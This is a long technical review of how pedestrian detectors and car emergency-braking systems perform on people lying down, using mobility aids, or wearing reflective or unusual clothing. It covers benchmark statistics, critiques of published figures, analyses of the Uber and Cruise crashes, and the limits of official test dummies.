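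Hidden joints affected detection more than any of these postures. The average miss rate rose by 21.1 points when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points for a joint in the arms or shoulders, and 4.7 points for an eye, an ear or the nose. Posture and visibility overlap here because the annotators also marked a joint as hidden when the person's own body covered it. A person seen from the side often has one arm and part of one leg hidden, which could account for some of the side-view gap.

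The study doesn't show how often detectors miss people who crouch or lie down. A crouching person has bent knees, so they would be in the same group as people walking, and the detectors found that group more easily. The minimum box height of 60 pixels would also exclude most people lying down.

### The claim that cars miss four in five people lying on the road at night

Collisions with people lying on the road are rare but often fatal. In Japanese police data for 2012 to 2016, people lying on the road made up 0.6% of pedestrian casualties and 8.3% of pedestrian deaths. Barua and Hitosugi (2026), in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Detecting Pedestrians Lying on the Road*, cite earlier studies of police records that put the fatality rate at 33.0%, which they call more than double the rate for upright pedestrians. If these figures cover the same casualties, the rate for all other pedestrians was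 only about 2%, far less than half. Police records don't show how often detectors miss people lying down.

Barua and Hitosugi write that standard driver assistance detects only 21.4% of people lying on the road at night, against 94.7% of people standing. The 21.4% comes from their own earlier paper, *Advanced Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion System for Detecting Falling Humans* (2025), which introduced AFODS, a system that combines thermal and near-infrared cameras with ultrasonic sensors. Barua has applied for a patent on AFODS.

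The earlier paper describes 320 trials on a test track. A compressed-air rig made an adult-sized or child-sized dummy fall into the path of a vehicle 20 metres away. The vehicle travelled at 30 or 50 km/h in daylight, darkness, simulated rain or simulated fog, with 20 trials of each combination. For comparison with AFODS, the pair used an ordinary colour camera with a detector described only as "YOLOv3 or similar". They chose it to represent the industry standard, but it was not the system of any car on sale. The trials used only falling dummies, with none that were already lying on the road or that stayed standing.

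The 21.4% figure is not a possible result. Darkness accounts for 80 of the 320 trials, and finding the dummy in 17 of them would give 21.3%, while finding it in 18 would give 22.5%. The 98.2% that the paper reports for AFODS in darkness is also impossible with 80 trials. The paper reports that AFODS detected dummies at an average distance of 41.5 metres, although they fell only 20 metres from the vehicle. It also gives the light level at night as 0 lux, which means no light, and does not mention headlamps. A colour camera could not detect a dummy in any posture under those conditions.

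The later paper describes the evidence differently. It states that all the performance data come from simulation and that nobody has evaluated a physical prototype. It identifies the comparison detector as MobileNet-SSD v2 rather than YOLOv3, and it reports a detection rate for AFODS of 98.2% in clear daylight and 95.6% on a dry road at night. Its headline improvement of 76.8 percentage points is the difference between AFODS's rate by day and the comparison detector's rate of 21.4% at night. According to a note under one table, the 21.4% is not an independently verified measurement.

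Simulated trials can still be informative if they compare systems under the same conditions, and the later paper contains one such comparison. Using an ordinary colour camera, MobileNet-SSD v2 found 21.4% of the people lying down, while YOLOv7-Tiny, retrained by the pair, found 52.3% on what they describe as the same test set. A different detector and new training more than doubled the rate without a new sensor, so the 21.4% seems to be due to a weak comparison detector at least as much as to any general limit of cameras.

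The paper's injury estimates need similar care. It puts the chance of a critical or fatal head injury at 66.2% for a person struck at 50 km/h without braking, and at 0.7% with AFODS on a rainy night. The second figure assumes that AFODS detects the person after a delay of 0.8 seconds. But by the paper's own account, AFODS misses 10.6% of people in those conditions. If the car hits them at full speed, the average risk comes to about 7.6%, more than ten times the published figure:

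0.894 × 0.7% + 0.106 × 66.2% ≈ 7.6%

Researchers often test their own systems, as the NREC team did with MFC. This is legitimate, but they choose the comparison detectors, the settings and often the test cases, and any of these choices can favour their own design. The best safeguard is for outsiders to repeat the test. The NREC team released its images and scoring code for this purpose, and Barua and Hitosugi have also posted code and data. Until somebody independent tests production cars with people or realistic dummies lying on the road, the 21.4% should not be used as an estimate of how well those cars detect them, although the figure's faults are not evidence that production cars do any better.

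### What a fair test would need

A fair test would report the number of people found and missed for each posture separately. "Not upright" is too broad a category, because someone kneeling has almost the same proportions as someone standing, unlike someone lying across the road. The direction of the body matters too, since a person lying along the road has a much narrower and usually somewhat taller bounding box in the image than one lying across it. The test should also include upright people for comparison, ideally the same people in the same clothes, at the same places and distances. Otherwise the effects of darkness, wet asphalt or tall grass can be mistaken for effects of posture.

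Testers should set the confidence threshold beforehand, using other images, and report false alarms at that threshold. The images without people should include bags, blankets, tyres and dark patches on the road, which a detector might mistake for somebody lying down. Collections made mainly for training, such as Huang and Ramanan's pictures of pedestrians in danger, can also provide test cases, as long as no image used in training is used in the test.

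For a moving car, the share of frames in which a detector finds the person is less important than how soon it finds them. Time to first detection measures this delay:

Time to first detection = time of the first valid detection − time at which the person could first have been detected

Testers have to define in advance when the clock starts and stops. They might start it, for instance, when the person is fully in view within 60 metres. In an invented example, a camera on a car travelling at 50 km/h films a person lying ahead for four seconds at 20 frames a second. One detector finds the person in every other frame. A second finds nothing for two seconds and then finds the person in every frame. Both miss the person in half of the 80 frames, but the second detector reacts two seconds later, after the car has travelled another 28 metres. If the car acts only after detections in three consecutive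 frames, however, the first detector never triggers it. Testers therefore also have to state how many consecutive detections they require.

Rare postures also make it hard to test enough people. If a detector's true miss rate is p, the probability that it finds all of n independent people is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

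p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a detector misses none of 300 people, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%. With no misses among 60 people the limit is 4.9%, and with none among 20 it is 14%. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Comparing two postures requires about 430 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the same people in both postures usually reduces that number, because it removes many of the differences between individuals.

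These calculations assume that each result is independent of the others, which is not true of frames that show the same person. A common correction estimates the effective number of tests from the number of frames per person, m, and the correlation between frames of the same person, ρ:

Effective number = total frames ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If a test uses 30 frames of each of ten people, and results for frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames provide about as much information as 19 independent tests. Detecting the person in every frame would rule out only miss rates above roughly 14%. The NREC benchmark probably has about 2,000 test images of unusual poses, but they come from video of a few people and mannequins, so its scores are much less certain than they would be with 2,000 independent images. Tests that repeatedly drop the same two dummies have the same weakness.

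A 30-item checklist proposed in July 2026 would require such details in every report on pedestrians who are not upright. It covers the person and posture, the scene, the sensors and data, the detector, its performance, and the vehicle's response. Researchers would give results for each posture with margins of error, the time and distance of the first detection, and the total delay from camera to brakes. They would also have to separate training and test images by person, place and event, so that neighbouring frames of one fall could not appear in both sets.

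Several items on the checklist address the faults behind the 21.4% claim. They cover the exact detector and version, the state of the headlamps, and whether each result was measured, simulated or calculated. The checklist sets no pass mark, and its single author, who has a patent application in this field, drew it up without an expert panel or trials in other laboratories. It is separate from official braking tests. A study could complete all 30 items with one mannequin on one stretch of road, and its report would be clear but its miss rate would still be highly uncertain.

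## Wheelchairs, costumes and clothing that change a person's outline

Wheelchairs and clothing, like falling or crouching, can make people look unfamiliar to a detector. A wheelchair hides part of its user's legs and adds wheels and a frame, a long robe covers the legs altogether, and reflective strips at night can make a body appear as a set of bright bars. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly with students posing as wheelchair and cane users and with dummies crossing in front of cars, but there is very little research on costumes.

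### How equipment and clothing alter the picture

Someone in a wheelchair, seen from the side, might fill a box 1.1 metres wide and 1.3 metres high, a width-to-height ratio of 0.85. The formula for upright anchors then gives a best possible overlap of 0.53, barely above the usual cut-off. From the front, the same person and chair are perhaps 65 centimetres wide, and the best overlap is 0.83. The shape of the box should therefore cause problems for upright anchors mainly in side views.

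Annotators also have to decide whether to include the wheelchair in the person's box. If they draw a box 60 pixels wide around the person alone, and the detector returns one of the same height but 110 pixels wide around both person and chair, the IoU is 60 ÷ 110 = 0.55. The detector has found the person, but its box counts as a hit if the benchmark requires an IoU of 0.5 and as a miss if it requires 0.75.

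Datasets differ in what they count as a pedestrian. EuroCity Persons counts wheelchair users as riders, while Brown, Berrio Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users*, merged three driving datasets and put strollers, seated people and some riders into the pedestrian category. A detector trained on those labels may learn to classify a pram as a pedestrian, which does no harm when a car has to brake but makes pedestrian scores hard to compare. The merged colour images used for training contain 129,825 pedestrians and 41 scooters. The team gave errors on rare categories more weight during training, but its validation images contain no scooters, so it couldn't use them to test whether this improved scooter detection.

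Clothing can change a person's appearance within the bounding box without changing the box itself. A patterned costume adds unfamiliar texture where the filters usually process plain cloth, and a robe hides the gap between the legs. Hidden leg joints raised the miss rate in the Karlsruhe and Boston study, but it did not test robes, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so a strip of it lit by a car's headlamps looks far brighter than the cloth around it. The camera may overexpose the strip, or darken the whole picture to compensate, making a black coat indistinguishable from the night background.

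### Not found, or found and mislabelled

A detector that sorts people into several categories can fail on a cane user by returning no box, or by returning a good box marked "pedestrian". Scores for each category mix the two errors:

Recall for a category = share of its people boxed × share of those boxes with the right label

In a hypothetical example, detector A draws boxes around 95 of 100 cane users but labels only 19 of them as cane users. Detector B draws boxes around 20 and labels 19 correctly. Both have a recall of 19% for cane users. A car that braked for any person it detected would brake for 95 of the cane users with detector A and 20 with detector B.

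Average precision has the same weakness, and it penalises mislabelling twice, because a cane user marked "pedestrian" counts as a miss in the cane-user category and a false alarm in the pedestrian category. Researchers can separate labelling errors from detection errors by merging all categories into "person" and scoring the same boxes again. The label is useful for tasks such as predicting how long somebody will take to cross the road, but it matters much less than the box for emergency braking.

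### Mobility aids in a Montreal car park

In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) present more than 28,000 labelled images of people with and without mobility aids, filmed at Polytechnique Montréal. They recorded three videos on one day from two positions, using a camera fixed to streetlight poles four metres above a car park. Graduate students took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. None of them uses such an aid in daily life, so they may not move quite as real users do.

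The team fine-tuned seven detectors pretrained on COCO using its own images: Faster R-CNN, CenterNet, YOLOX, DETR, Deformable DETR, DINO and RT-DETR. Only Faster R-CNN uses anchors, and it scored almost as high overall as YOLOX, the best detector, so using anchors did not hurt performance much here. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5 for the three best detectors.

| Category | YOLOX (%) | Faster R-CNN (%) | Deformable DETR (%) |
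|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 66.2 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Cane user | 16.2 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| Walking with a walker | 46.9 | 71.6 | 33.1 |
| Resting with a walker | 79.5 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
| Alone in a wheelchair | 88.9 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| Pushing an empty wheelchair | 39.5 | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Wheelchair user and pusher, as a group | 98.3 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| The pusher in such a group | 92.3 | 95.9 | 89.8 |
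| The wheelchair user in such a group | 97.6 | 97.3 | 93.3 |

No detector scored above 26.5% on cane users. Liu and colleagues suggest that a cane is too thin to detect reliably, so the detectors classify its user as an ordinary pedestrian. A rough calculation from the camera's resolution and field of view supports this, since a cane 2 centimetres thick would be about one pixel wide at 15 metres. All seven detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians, and wheelchair users with walker users. The low scores for people pushing an empty wheelchair may have a similar cause, since these people look much like those pushing an occupied one.

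In most of these errors, the detector seems to box the person correctly but assign the wrong label. YOLOX scored 92.3% on people pushing an occupied wheelchair and 66.2% on pedestrians without a mobility aid. Posture can hardly explain the difference, since both groups walk upright. The occupied wheelchair makes a pusher's category obvious, whereas only the absence of an aid distinguishes a pedestrian from the other categories.

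The team also ran tracking programs, which link one person's boxes from frame to frame, and the results support the same conclusion. One measure was detection accuracy, TP ÷ (TP + FN + FP), averaged over a range of overlap requirements. In one test video, CenterNet with a tracker called ByteTrack scored 61% for everyone but only 29% for pedestrians without an aid, although 45% of all the boxes had that label. The overall figure could hardly be so high if wrong labels counted as errors, so it presumably ignores them. In that case, the detector found far more people than its scores by category suggest. A published detection rate with all categories merged would be better evidence than this inference.

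The scores also depend on the test video. On the video that contributed nothing to training, every method had a tracking score below 10% for cane users. On the other test video, the best scores for cane users were above 60%, but more than 13,000 frames of that video were in the training set. The detectors may have learned to recognise those particular students in those clothes. The test videos contain only 52 tracks in total, so even the large differences between detectors for people using walkers may not hold for other people.

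The results are encouraging for cars because they show that a detector can learn to recognise wheelchair users when trained on thousands of images of them. A major limitation is that they don't measure how often a detector trained on ordinary street images, where wheelchairs are under-represented or absent, would miss wheelchair users seen from windscreen height.

### Wheelchairs and walking aids in web photographs

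Sharma, Hade and Tian's *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* introduces the Bowling Green Vulnerable Pedestrian (BGVP) dataset. Its 2,000 images come mainly from the internet and offer more variety than photographs of one car park. They contain 5,932 labelled people in four categories. The "With Disability" category covers anyone with a wheelchair, walker, mobility scooter, crutches or cane, whatever their age. The team trained five detectors on 1,405 of the images and tested them on 196. The table shows average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

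| Category | People in the dataset | Lowest of five detectors (%) | Highest of five detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With disability | 942 | 61.4 | 68.0 |
| Children without disability | 1,646 | 50.0 | 56.4 |
| Non-vulnerable | 2,529 | 36.5 | 47.8 |
| Elderly without disability | 815 | 29.3 | 52.4 |

People with a disability have the highest scores, although there are far fewer of them than non-vulnerable people. Sharma and colleagues think the regular shapes of wheelchairs and canes help the detectors. The Montreal results support this for wheelchairs but not for canes. The BGVP category combines all the aids, so its average could easily mask poor detection of people with canes.

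The low scores for elderly people are mostly due to labelling. One member of the team decided who looked 50 or older, which is hard to judge from a photograph, and two of the detectors often marked elderly people as non-vulnerable, though a car would still brake for them. It is more worrying that all five detectors often failed to box people of any category in images with dark backgrounds.

### Reflective clothing in front of real cars

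Whole-car tests show how clothing can impair pedestrian detection by systems already on sale. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, on three 2023 models: the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crossing at night at 40 km/h while an adult dummy moved across its path. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective running jacket over black, or black with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. Lamps added an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing; American federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

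The Forester hit the dummy in only one of 53 runs, when the dummy wore the strips in 10 lux of light. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives these average reductions in speed before impact for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

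| Car | Added light | Black (%) | White (%) | Reflective jacket (%) | Reflective strips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30 | 38 | 53 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31 | 33 | 58 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84 | 32 | 62 | 0 |

Without added light, the CR-V did not slow for any outfit, so only the runs with added light can show whether reflective clothing worsened its response. Under 20 lux, it slowed by 39% for the dummy in black and not at all for the dummy in reflective strips. The CX-5 slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothing in two of the three lighting conditions, but it never slowed for the strips.

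Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate segments rather than as a whole person. That would fit the Mazda's results, because the jacket was one large bright area. It explains the Honda's failure with the jacket less well, unless a bright torso above invisible legs also counts as a broken outline. The braking tests can't settle this, because they don't show whether a system missed the dummy, took it for something else or gave it too low a score.

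Honda replied that it would analyse the results of what it called "non-standard" testing, according to Streetsblog's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025). The testing did differ from the institute's regular test, in which the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. But the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating at night on that regular test. Kidd and Spivey warn that a fixed specification for dummies may encourage car makers to design for the dummy, and they recommend varying its clothes.

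Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow clothing. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motoring organisation, dressed a dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The outfit met ANSI Class 3, a standard for road workers' clothing. Four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 approached it at 40 km/h, five times in each condition. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting.

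| Car | Collisions avoided at night, ordinary clothes | Collisions avoided at night, high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Together, the cars avoided 12 of 20 collisions with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes, but these totals don't show that the Accord failed to warn or brake in any of the five night runs with high-visibility clothes. It had responded in three of the five with ordinary clothes. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If clothing made no difference, three responses in ten runs would all fall among the ordinary clothes about one time in twelve. But the CR-V's results point in the same direction, which makes chance less likely.

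In daylight, the Accord avoided the dummy every time when the dummy wore the same high-visibility clothes. The reflective material shining in the headlamps is therefore a more likely cause than the fluorescent cloth alone, but AAA did not test the two separately.

### Umbrellas, bags and costumes

The clearest measurements of carried objects come from Canada, where engineers ran more than 1,000 track tests on 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021. They tested five of the cars with an adult dummy that wore a hat and dark jacket and carried a bag and umbrella. All five avoided this dummy less often than the standard one. Two of the five avoided every collision when the dummy had the hat, jacket and bag but no umbrella. When the umbrella was added, they hit the dummy so hard that the engineers lowered the test speed by 5 km/h, so the umbrella seems to have caused the collisions.

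Two of the five cars warned earlier when the dummy had the umbrella but still hit it more often than they hit the standard dummy, so late detection does not fully explain the collisions. The colour of the clothing had no significant effect, and standing the dummy on a scooter did not worsen the results for the two cars tested. The engineers conclude that a changed silhouette matters more than a changed colour. This is plausible, though they tried few accessories and tested each car with only some of them. They also contradict themselves on whether a child dummy's backpack led to more collisions or fewer.

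No published test seems to give a miss rate for people wearing carnival costumes, long robes or capes, or carrying furniture or other large loads. Anecdotes and single pictures of a missed person can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Researchers have also designed printed patterns that make detectors miss the wearer, but these are deliberate attacks and so are weak evidence about ordinary clothes.

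## What the vehicle does with a late or uncertain detection

After a pedestrian detector returns a box, the car's software has to link it to boxes from earlier frames, decide what the object is, predict where it will go and judge whether to brake. A late detection, or a label that keeps changing, can cause problems at any of these steps. In the two crashes that outsiders have investigated most closely, the car's sensors had registered the person several seconds before the impact.

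### From separate boxes to a decision to brake

Tracking software predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame and looks for a new box near that place. If it finds one, it updates the object's position and speed. If it finds none for several frames, it drops the object. Because a single box may be a false alarm, many systems wait for several detections before they act.

This wait is short if the detector is reliable and long if it isn't. If a detector finds a person in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the average number of frames until it has found them n times in a row is

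Average wait = (1 − p^n) ÷ [p^n × (1 − p)]

Getting three detections in a row takes an average of 3.7 frames when the chance of detection in each frame is 0.9, and 14 frames when it is 0.5. At 20 frames a second, those waits are about 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in the extra half second. Real misses tend to come in runs, so any one delay may be far from the average.

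The software uses an object's label to predict how it will move. It may predict that a car will follow its lane, whereas a pedestrian may stop, turn back or cross. If the predicted path meets the vehicle's own, the software must determine whether and how hard to brake. Braking hard for a shadow could cause a rear-end collision, so designers have a good reason to make the system wait until the detection is fairly certain.

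### What a few metres cost

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a,

Stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 6.9 metres before it starts to slow and another 13.8 metres before it stops. It therefore needs about 21 metres. If the system first recognises the person at a distance d that is too short for this, the car hits them at

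Impact speed = √[v² − 2a × (d − v × t)]

| Distance at which the system recognises the person | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 21 m | The car stops in time |
| 20 m | 11 km/h |
| 18 m | 22 km/h |
| 15 m | 32 km/h |
| 12 m | 40 km/h |
| 10 m | 44 km/h |

The impact speed rises steeply at first as braking is delayed, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. A car that would have stopped just short of a person hits them at about 16 km/h if it waits two more frames, or a tenth of a second, before braking.

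### What lidar and radar add

Many automated cars also carry lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, and radar, which does the same with radio waves. Both work in the dark and can measure the distance to an object without recognising it, so they can pick up an obstacle that the camera's detector has missed. Combining the sensors' evidence is called sensor fusion, and its designers have to decide what the car should do when the sensors disagree.

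People lying on the ground are harder for lidar to detect too. A standing adult 50 metres away covers a vertical angle of about 2 degrees, so a lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart would hit them with about five beams. Somebody lying across the road, 30 centimetres high, covers about a third of a degree and would reflect one beam at most. The software may discard that reflection as part of the road surface. Radar measures speed towards or away from the car very well, but someone lying still approaches the car at the same speed as the road does, and someone crossing at right angles approaches at almost the same speed. Driver-assistance systems often ignore stationary radar reflections because signs, bridges and drain covers produce so many of them.

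Even when lidar or radar does register the person, the software still has to decide how an unidentified object will behave.

### Tempe, 2018: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, obtained the system's records, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces how the system labelled the woman and predicted her path.

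| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
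| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to provide a short history, the software still predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The worst label was "other", because the software predicted that these objects would not move and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking in.

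The other sensors gave the car plenty of warning. Lidar registered her 5.2 seconds before the impact, but the forward camera's recording shows her only from about two seconds before it. At 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car was roughly 47 metres away. With the delay and braking used in the example above, it would have needed about 38 metres to stop.

The rules for emergency braking then delayed and weakened the car's response. When the software finally predicted a collision, it began a one-second pause during which it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this pause because it was worried about false alarms. After the pause, the system could brake at its full permitted strength only if that would prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late to do so, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63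 km/h.

The system therefore detected the pedestrian, but its classification, path prediction and braking decision failed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's weak safety procedures contributed.

The investigators attribute the missing "pedestrian" label to the setting, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The bicycle at her side may also have contributed, since the software twice labelled her a bicycle, but the records don't show how much of the error came from her outline and how much from her location.

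Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when braking can only soften the impact. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Volvo simulated the car's factory-fitted braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Both companies had an interest in a favourable result, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

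### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by its lawyers and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the separate timelines from both reports.

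The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Less than a second later, the taxi stopped tracking her continuously and recognised her only intermittently. She landed face down in its lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

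Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. That describes the period before the first collision, but not the last two seconds, when she was tumbling over the other car and landing on the road. Most training data probably doesn't include such a sequence. The published timings don't show whether her posture, the other car or her closeness to the taxi caused the gaps.

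The taxi still braked because its sensors detected something in the space ahead and its software treated it as a possible vulnerable person. This was a safer way to treat an unidentified object than Uber's, but the braking command came only a quarter of a second before impact and slowed the taxi by less than 1 km/h.

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, without time to recognise her first. Exponent also concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted to the first collision. This seems inconsistent with its own calculation, since the first collision happened about two seconds before the last moment when braking would have avoided her. Koopman argues more convincingly that the taxi should have treated a car hitting a pedestrian in the next lane as a warning in itself.

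A different error caused the dragging. The software had an inaccurate estimate of the woman's position, so it treated the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact rather than make an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not recognise this as a place to stop. The taxi moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 12 km/h. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi stopped only because the resistance of her body had made one wheel turn differently from the others.

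In Exponent's view, the intermittent labels did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The failure was in locating her. Koopman points out that the taxi's own body also blocked much of the lidar's view of her. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In a document from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Cruise says the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground".

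### Crashes that do not show a missed detection

A car can also hit a pedestrian it detected promptly. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two waiting vehicles. The taxi was travelling at 27 km/h and braked. Waymo said its system had detected her and slowed the taxi (The Washington Times, 2026).

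With the delay and braking used above, a car at that speed needs about 8 metres to stop. If she came into view any closer, even immediate detection would not have prevented the collision. Whether the taxi should have been going more slowly beside a queue of cars outside a school is a separate question. NHTSA (2026) opened its own inquiry five days after the crash. In November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the inquiry but reported no outcome, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not determine the cause.

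Less is known about the death of a 71-year-old man on a motorway in Vallejo, California, on 22 October 2026. *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the highway patrol's first reading of the car's video, the man walked from the right shoulder into the path of a Tesla travelling at about 113 km/h, and the car braked and swerved left before hitting him. At that speed, the same assumptions give a stopping distance of about 86 metres.

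The driver told police that Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was on. The system requires driver supervision, so either the driver or the system could have braked. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉美国 FSD 再陷致命事故* noted in early November that the police had not published any check of the vehicle's data or any finding of fault. The video is therefore evidence against a complete failure to notice the man, but it does not show what the system detected or when. The police believe that at least one other vehicle then hit him as he lay on the road. That collision would be more relevant to unusual postures, but nobody has identified the vehicle.

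### The dummies in official braking tests

Official tests cover only a few of these situations. In 2024, the United States issued a federal standard for automatic braking, FMVSS 127, which most new cars must meet by September 2029. In the European Union, cars must meet UN Regulation 152, while Euro NCAP, a consumer safety programme, runs a wider set of tests for its star ratings.

| Test | Dummies | What the dummies do | Light |
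|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 | Adult and child | The adult walks or runs across, stands in the lane or walks along it; the child runs out from behind parked cars | Day, and night for some scenarios |
| UN Regulation 152 | Child | Crosses at walking pace | Day |
| Euro NCAP, 2023 protocol | Adult and child | Walk or run across, walk along the road, cross in front of a turning car or appear behind a reversing one | Day, and night for some scenarios |

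All these dummies are upright, and they usually wear a black long-sleeved top and blue trousers. None of the listed scenarios includes a person who is lying, falling or crouching, or who has a wheelchair, walking frame, umbrella, long robe or reflective strips. Euro NCAP revised its protocols for 2026, so its newest tests may include variations that are missing from the 2023 list. The American standard requires automatic braking for pedestrians only up to 73 km/h, well below the speed of the Tesla in Vallejo.

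This narrow choice is practical because laboratories need a dummy that they can hit repeatedly with the same result, and most pedestrians hit by cars are on their feet. The American standard checks for false alarms by having the car drive over a steel plate on the road, which must not trigger hard braking, but no scenario has a person lying there. A car whose software ignored everything below knee height could therefore pass both the pedestrian tests and the steel-plate test.

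## People and machines compared at recognising unusual poses

Most experiments that compare human and machine vision on unusual poses use objects such as fire engines, guitars and canoes, not people. The task is to name one object that fills much of the picture, whereas a pedestrian detector has to find a person somewhere in a street. "Pose" in these experiments also means only the direction a rigid object faces. Someone lying straight on the road looks roughly like a standing person turned by 90 degrees, but no rotation of a standing person would produce the shape of a crouching one. The results are therefore more relevant to people lying down than to people crouching.

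### Early tests on rotated objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 objects found near roads, including 20 vehicles, against a plain background. They showed the renders to Inception-v3, a classifier that gives each picture one of 1,000 labels and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. It labelled 83% of the renders correctly when the objects were upright and at ordinary distances. When the team chose the rotation, position and distance at random, its accuracy for the median object was only 3.09%.

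Rotation alone doesn't explain that figure, because random distances made many objects very small. The team therefore also took poses in which the classifier had named the object correctly and changed one setting at a time. The median forward or backward tilt needed to cause an error was 8 degrees. However, these starting poses came from the random set, and many were presumably already close to failure, so an upright bus would not usually become unrecognisable after such a small tilt.

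YOLOv3, an object detector, had the same weakness. The team gave it poses that Inception-v3 had misnamed with a confidence of at least 0.9, and it also got 75.5% of them wrong. The test covered only the 13 objects whose categories YOLOv3 could detect. Because Inception-v3 had already misnamed every pose in the test, 75.5% is not an error rate for rotated objects in general.

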